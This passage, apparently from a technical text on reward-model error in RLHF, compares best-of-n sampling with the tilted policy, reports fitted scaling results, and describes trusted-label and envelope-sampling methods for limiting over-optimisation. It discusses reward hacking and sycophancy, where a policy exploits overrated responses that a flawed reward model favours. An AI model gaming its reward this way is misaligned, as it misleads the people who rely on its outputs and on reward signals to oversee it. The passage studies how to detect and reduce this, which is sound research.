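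When the reward model has errors, a trained policy may be safer or less safe than the tilted policy it targets, for reasons beyond limited network capacity and early stopping. RL learns only from responses it samples. If an overrated response has a base probability of one in a billion, a run of a million samples will probably never produce it unless training first makes similar responses more likely. The tilted policy would return it often if its score were high enough. But a network shares its weights across prompts, so once training finds a trick that raises scores on one prompt, the trick can spread to others.

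In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the tilted policy, which they approximated by exponential weights on a large pool of responses. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each. They evaluated on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They then fitted a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, to the highest average gold reward for each reward model. The table gives the $R^2$ for every setting.

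| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noise-free | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noise-free | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Noise-free | 0.972 | 0.970 |

In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. Curves in $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse, with $R^2$ of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest model with noise-free labels. A curve in $\log M$ fitted that model's results almost equally well, with $R^2$ of 0.990, so those results don't single out the square root.

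The theory behind the fit also suggests how far to optimise. For normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the earlier limit on the gain from $K$ nats becomes, with only $M$ comparisons to learn from,

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond $K\approx\log(2pM)$ a larger budget can't raise the limit. Doubling the data therefore justifies about 0.69 more nats, or twice as many draws. Since $p$ is unknown, the formula indicates how $n$ should grow with the data but not where to start.

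The study doesn't compare the two policies' rewards at equal KL, and its design leaves out the case where they differ most. A policy confined to a pool of 8,192 responses can't multiply a response's weight by more than 8,192, and it can't select an overrated response that is missing from the pool. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and trained policies to future work.

### Choosing n or β with trusted labels

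A small set of trusted labels, for example from experts, can show where to stop increasing $n$. Labeling random base-policy responses is inefficient because few of them score high enough to be likely selections. For $n=64$, 95% of selected responses come from the top 4.6% of the score ranking, and 200 random responses would include only about nine from that range.

A better method is to label winners. Draw and score a pool for each of many prompts, then select winners for $n=1,2,4,\dots,64$ and label equal numbers from each of these seven settings. Every label then helps to estimate every $T(n)$. A labelled response at quantile $u$ gets the weight

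$$\frac{n\,u^{n-1}}{\frac17\sum_k k\,u^{k-1}},$$

where $k$ runs over the seven settings, and the average of weight times true reward estimates $T(n)$. No weight exceeds 7, so 210 labels are worth at least 30 direct labels for each $n$, and the standard error is at most about 0.18 standard deviations of true reward. That is enough to detect a large decline but not to locate the peak exactly. This matters little when the curve is flat near the peak, as it was between $n=400$ and $n=600$ in the example. If two settings look equally good, the smaller $n$ is cheaper and less exposed to overrated responses.

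For the tilted policy, the user can apply the weights $\lambda_i$ to a scored pool, sample responses in proportion to these weights, label them, and lower $\beta$ only while $h$ and $r$ remain positively correlated among them. Any response with a large share of the weight is worth labeling individually, since an error in its score can decide the result.

Dandapanthula and colleagues extend this idea by sampling the responses to be labelled from an "envelope", a distribution that gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability any tilted policy might give it if the reward model were wrong by a limited amount. In practice, they sample from the policy optimised against the current reward model and accept its rarer outputs with higher probability.

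Suppose that, in their stylised model, 100 overrated bad responses have a total base probability of 0.1%, and each label corrects only the response it belongs to. By their theorem, about 1,500 envelope labels correct all 100 with 95% probability. With 71,000 base-policy labels, enough errors remain for strong optimisation to make the bad responses dominate. A real reward model generalises from its labels, so the difference should be smaller in practice. But in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), envelope labels reduced reward hacking and base-policy labels did not.

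Best-of-n also allows a stress test that the tilted policy doesn't. Suppose an expert labels 100 winners of best-of-1,000 on one prompt and finds none of them bad. With 95% confidence, fewer than 3% of such winners are bad, so bad responses at the very top of the ranking have a total base probability below about 0.003%. Best-of-16 would then return one of them less than 0.05% of the time. The inference is weaker if the winners come from many prompts, because the failures may be concentrated on a few prompts where the base policy often produces them. Reducing $n$ helps much less on those prompts. For the tilted policy, a base probability of 0.003% doesn't limit how often bad responses are returned unless the score is also bounded.
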